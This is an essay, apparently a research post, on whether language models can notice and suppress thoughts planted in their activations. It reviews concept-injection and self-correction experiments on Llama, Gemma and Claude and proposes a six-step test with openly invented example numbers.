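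The sentences that Gemma reworded to avoid a forbidden concept are a similar case. It changed "covered with snow" to "covered with white" when told not to think about snow, and "bubble wrap" to "cushioning air pockets" when told not to think about plastic. The original sentences did bring up the forbidden concept. But the researcher left miscopied sentences out of the analysis, so the results do not show whether snow became weaker in Gemma's activations or only disappeared from its text.

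### A planted thought and no order to stop it

McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 38 prompts, each asking for an explanation. They added an unrelated concept at every token, strongly enough that Llama's first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, Llama began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still contained a stray reference to optics.

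Llama restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and 3.8% of all its answers improved after a restart. Four smaller models improved after a restart in less than 1% of their answers. There were no restarts in 7,892 answers without a planted concept.

A control experiment suggests that Llama restarted because its answer was visibly off topic, though it might also have sensed the planted concept and resisted it. The researchers copied the beginnings of these off-topic answers into a fresh conversation and added nothing to Llama's activations. The model restarted on 7% to 13.5% of these trials, compared with 2% to 3% of matched trials in which the concept was still being added. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half in the matched trials. So reading off-topic text is enough to prompt a restart, and the planted concept makes recovery harder. People do much the same thing when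 they reread a paragraph they wrote and notice that it has wandered off topic. Lindsey would not count this as introspection, because his definition excludes anything a model could infer from its own output.

What happened after the restart is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 of the recoveries and compared three conditions, adding the concept in all of them. When Llama started from nothing, its answers scored 8.7 for relevance. When it continued from a passage of ordinary on-topic text, they scored 30.4. The text Llama actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Having on-topic text to continue from therefore accounts for

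(30.4 − 8.7) / (54.5 − 8.7) = 21.7 / 45.8, or about 47%

of the improvement. The rest might come from Llama's own correction, which could be a better reminder than ordinary on-topic text, or from something inside the model that resisted the concept. Disabling 26 features that distinguish on-topic from off-topic answers cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while disabling random features did not reduce recoveries. Some internal activity therefore contributes to restarting, but it may be a response to the text Llama has already written.

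This is the only model test that combines a real intrusion, no instruction to suppress it, and a recovery. However, the researchers scored only the text. They also kept adding the concept until the answer ended, so Llama could at best have counteracted it.

Adding an instruction to get back on track after noticing a digression raised restarts to 31.7%, but a restart was no more likely to succeed. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction had a similar result, so a model can evidently learn to sound as if it is correcting itself without getting better at recovering.

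### Does obeying rule out control?

Human volunteers also follow instructions. Participants in a think/no-think experiment don't care whether a word like "roach" comes to mind, and they keep it out because a researcher asked them to. If following an instruction ruled out control over one's thoughts, these experiments could not show such control in people either.

Following an instruction can also take skill, because the person still has to carry it out. Older adults who failed to forget words when they could choose their own method succeeded after learning to suppress the words directly.

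But a system can respond to words without deciding anything. A voice-controlled lamp turns off when someone says "off". If Lindsey is right that an instruction marks text as deserving more or less attention, a model might follow "don't think about aquariums" in much the same way.

Models are more flexible than the lamp, since promises and threats also work on them. But the meaning of the prompt might still determine the response by itself. In Claude, calling a concept irrelevant worked better than forbidding it, although a user who does either wants much the same thing. If Claude were trying to suppress the thought, we might expect it to use the more effective method in both cases. However, the older adults also needed the right wording, and this didn't show that they lacked control over their memories.

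A person or model that reliably weakens a thought on request therefore has some control over it, provided there was a thought to weaken. But compliance doesn't show whether the system decided to stop. To test that, researchers need to keep the wording the same and change the reasons for stopping, much as the patient who answered questions by imagining tennis or walking always heard the same cue. An equivalent test of stopping would give a model the same prompt about its thoughts each time, or no such prompt, and vary only whether the thought was worth keeping.

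### Reasons, awareness and a self

A thinker can stop a thought for a reason she did not choose herself. A man who stops brooding because his doctor advised it has still stopped. A model's goals come from its training and its users, and it would be unfair to dismiss them for that while accepting the goals that people get from parents and employers.

A more useful requirement is that the thought stops because it interferes with something the thinker is trying to do, without a separate order to stop it. Volunteers in the think/no-think task don't meet this requirement, nor does Claude when it copies sentences. People who reject a repeated word to earn a bonus do. Llama partly meets it, because the user wanted an explanation of probability and made no request about thoughts.

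A veto also requires noticing the thought, because people can't decide to stop a thought they haven't detected. Think/no-think trials in which retrieval seemed to stop before the word reached awareness therefore don't count as vetoes. For a model, the equivalent of noticing would be an internal signal that the thought is present, and the stopping would have to depend on that signal.

The model need not be able to describe the signal. Lindsey points out that people who can neither speak nor write can presumably still introspect. But he does require a model that reports thinking about love to represent the fact that it is having that thought, and not just be inclined to say "love". He says his experiments do not show this directly. Researchers who study intrusions in people rarely test it directly either, and mostly rely on their volunteers' reports.

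If noticing has to be a conscious experience, none of these experiments could show that a model had vetoed a thought. They could show it for a person only because we already assume that people are conscious.

It is harder to say what kind of self a veto requires. On Metzinger's account, the thinker must know that she could stop the thought. Gurnee and colleagues found some signs that models represent themselves. Words such as "AI" and "assistant" appeared in the J-space as specially trained models began to answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared, but these words never ranked highly in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to give Claude some representation of who is speaking. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) still list Claude's sense of self among its key differences from people. A model can also represent that it is an assistant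 without representing that it can stop a thought.

However, people often drop thoughts without thinking about themselves. Someone doing a crossword thinks of "otter", sees that it doesn't fit and drops it while still focused on the grid. If that counts as a veto, a model shouldn't need an elaborate picture of itself either. It would be enough for its stopping the thought to depend on a signal about its own state.

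Asking a model about itself would be a poor way to check. *Did I See It or Think It?* showed a model a picture, wrote an answer on its behalf and asked whether it had intended that answer. The model accepted 97% of the correct answers and rejected 99% of the unrelated ones. It accepted an unrelated word at most 1.3% of the time even after that word was planted in its activations, whereas planting a word in Claude often changed its judgement. The model may have been checking whether the answer matched the picture, which requires no knowledge of its own intentions.

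Stopping a thought doesn't require a lasting effect, since a person can stop a thought and have it again five minutes later. Forgetting is useful evidence in people because it shows that something happened to the memory. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and Dehaene and Naccache note that it lacks an enduring memory for events. The closest equivalent to forgetting would be a thought coming back less readily later in the same conversation.

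### A stronger test

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude a question about spiders, replacing "spider" with "ant" in its J-space changed its answer from 8 to 6. A stray thought of ants could therefore make the answer wrong, but the same thought would help if the question were about the insect that builds anthills.

The test would have six steps:

1. Ask the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and tell it to copy a sentence about a painting before answering. The copying gives it time to change its activations. Say nothing about ants or thoughts.
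2. Add the "ant" direction to the model's activations during the first few copied words, then stop adding it. Use a strength that produces some wrong answers but leaves the model coherent.
3. Measure how strongly ants remain at every later word. Use the J-lens and at least one measure that played no part in planting the concept.
4. Repeat this with the question about anthills, and with a neutral question such as the capital of Italy.
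5. Look for a signal that appears after the concept is planted and before it weakens. Hold that signal at its normal level, leave everything else alone, and see whether the concept still weakens.
6. On some trials, reveal the question only halfway through the sentence. If the model removes ants because they are unhelpful, the extra drop should begin after it learns what the question is.

Existing results suggest these steps are feasible. Gurnee and colleagues planted "lightning" in Claude while it read a user's message, and Claude reported lightning when asked about its thoughts but did not write the word before then. McKenzie and colleagues found that Llama recovered most often at intermediate strengths, so researchers would need to test several strengths. For the fifth step, researchers already know of features in Gemma that affect whether it reports a planted concept.

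Suppose, with invented numbers, that ants start at a strength of 10. Eight words later, they have fallen to 6 with the neutral question and 2 with the spider question. Some of the concept fades in any case, so the extra reduction is

6 − 2 = 4.

Suppose the signal is held at its normal level, and ants fall to 6 with the neutral question and 5 with the spider question. The spider question now reduces ants by only 1 more than the neutral question does, so 3 of the original 4 units of extra reduction depended on the signal.

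| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Ants fade equally with every question, whatever happens to the signal | The concept decays by itself |
| Ants fade equally with every question, but more slowly without the signal | The model clears away anything unusual, useful or not |
| Ants fade faster with the spider question, even without the signal | Thoughts of spiders probably crowd them out |
| Ants fade faster with the spider question only when the signal is intact, and last with the anthill question | The model detects the thought and removes it when it is unhelpful |
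| The model reports dismissing a stray thought, but ants fade no faster | The model can describe a veto without carrying one out |

The fourth result would be the best evidence yet for a mental veto in a model, but the signal might come from a clash between the answers 6 and 8 rather than from the thought of ants. That would matter less if the clash led the model to find and remove the thought, since people also notice distractions by the trouble they cause. Researchers could check where the signal comes from by planting concepts that disrupt the task without suggesting a rival answer.

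The thought of ants might also persist in a form the researchers did not measure, such as a reminder to avoid them. One check is to ask an unrelated question about insects afterwards and see whether the answer still leans towards ants.

Planting a thought is also unnatural, and a model could have ways of repairing the disturbance that it never uses on its ordinary thoughts. Researchers could instead suggest ants without naming them, by having the model read about a line of tiny creatures carrying crumbs from a picnic. But the passage would stay in the conversation, and the model might weaken the thought simply by paying less attention to the passage. Using both versions would help, because they have different weaknesses.

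The hardest question is whether the model decides to drop a thought, since training could produce a routine for clearing away unhelpful concepts that the model might run without weighing anything. To test this, researchers could make thinking about ants harmful for the current question but useful for the next one, and vary how many points each question is worth. A model that kept the thought when the second question was worth more, and dropped it when the first was, would be much closer to deciding.

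Researchers should give people the same test. Participants could learn that "ordeal" goes with "roach", then do a task in which "roach" sometimes helps and sometimes gets in the way, without being asked to suppress it. Researchers could record participants' brain activity, but they could not hold one signal at its normal level as precisely as they can in a model. Models could therefore end up providing better evidence than people on whether stopping a thought depends on noticing it.
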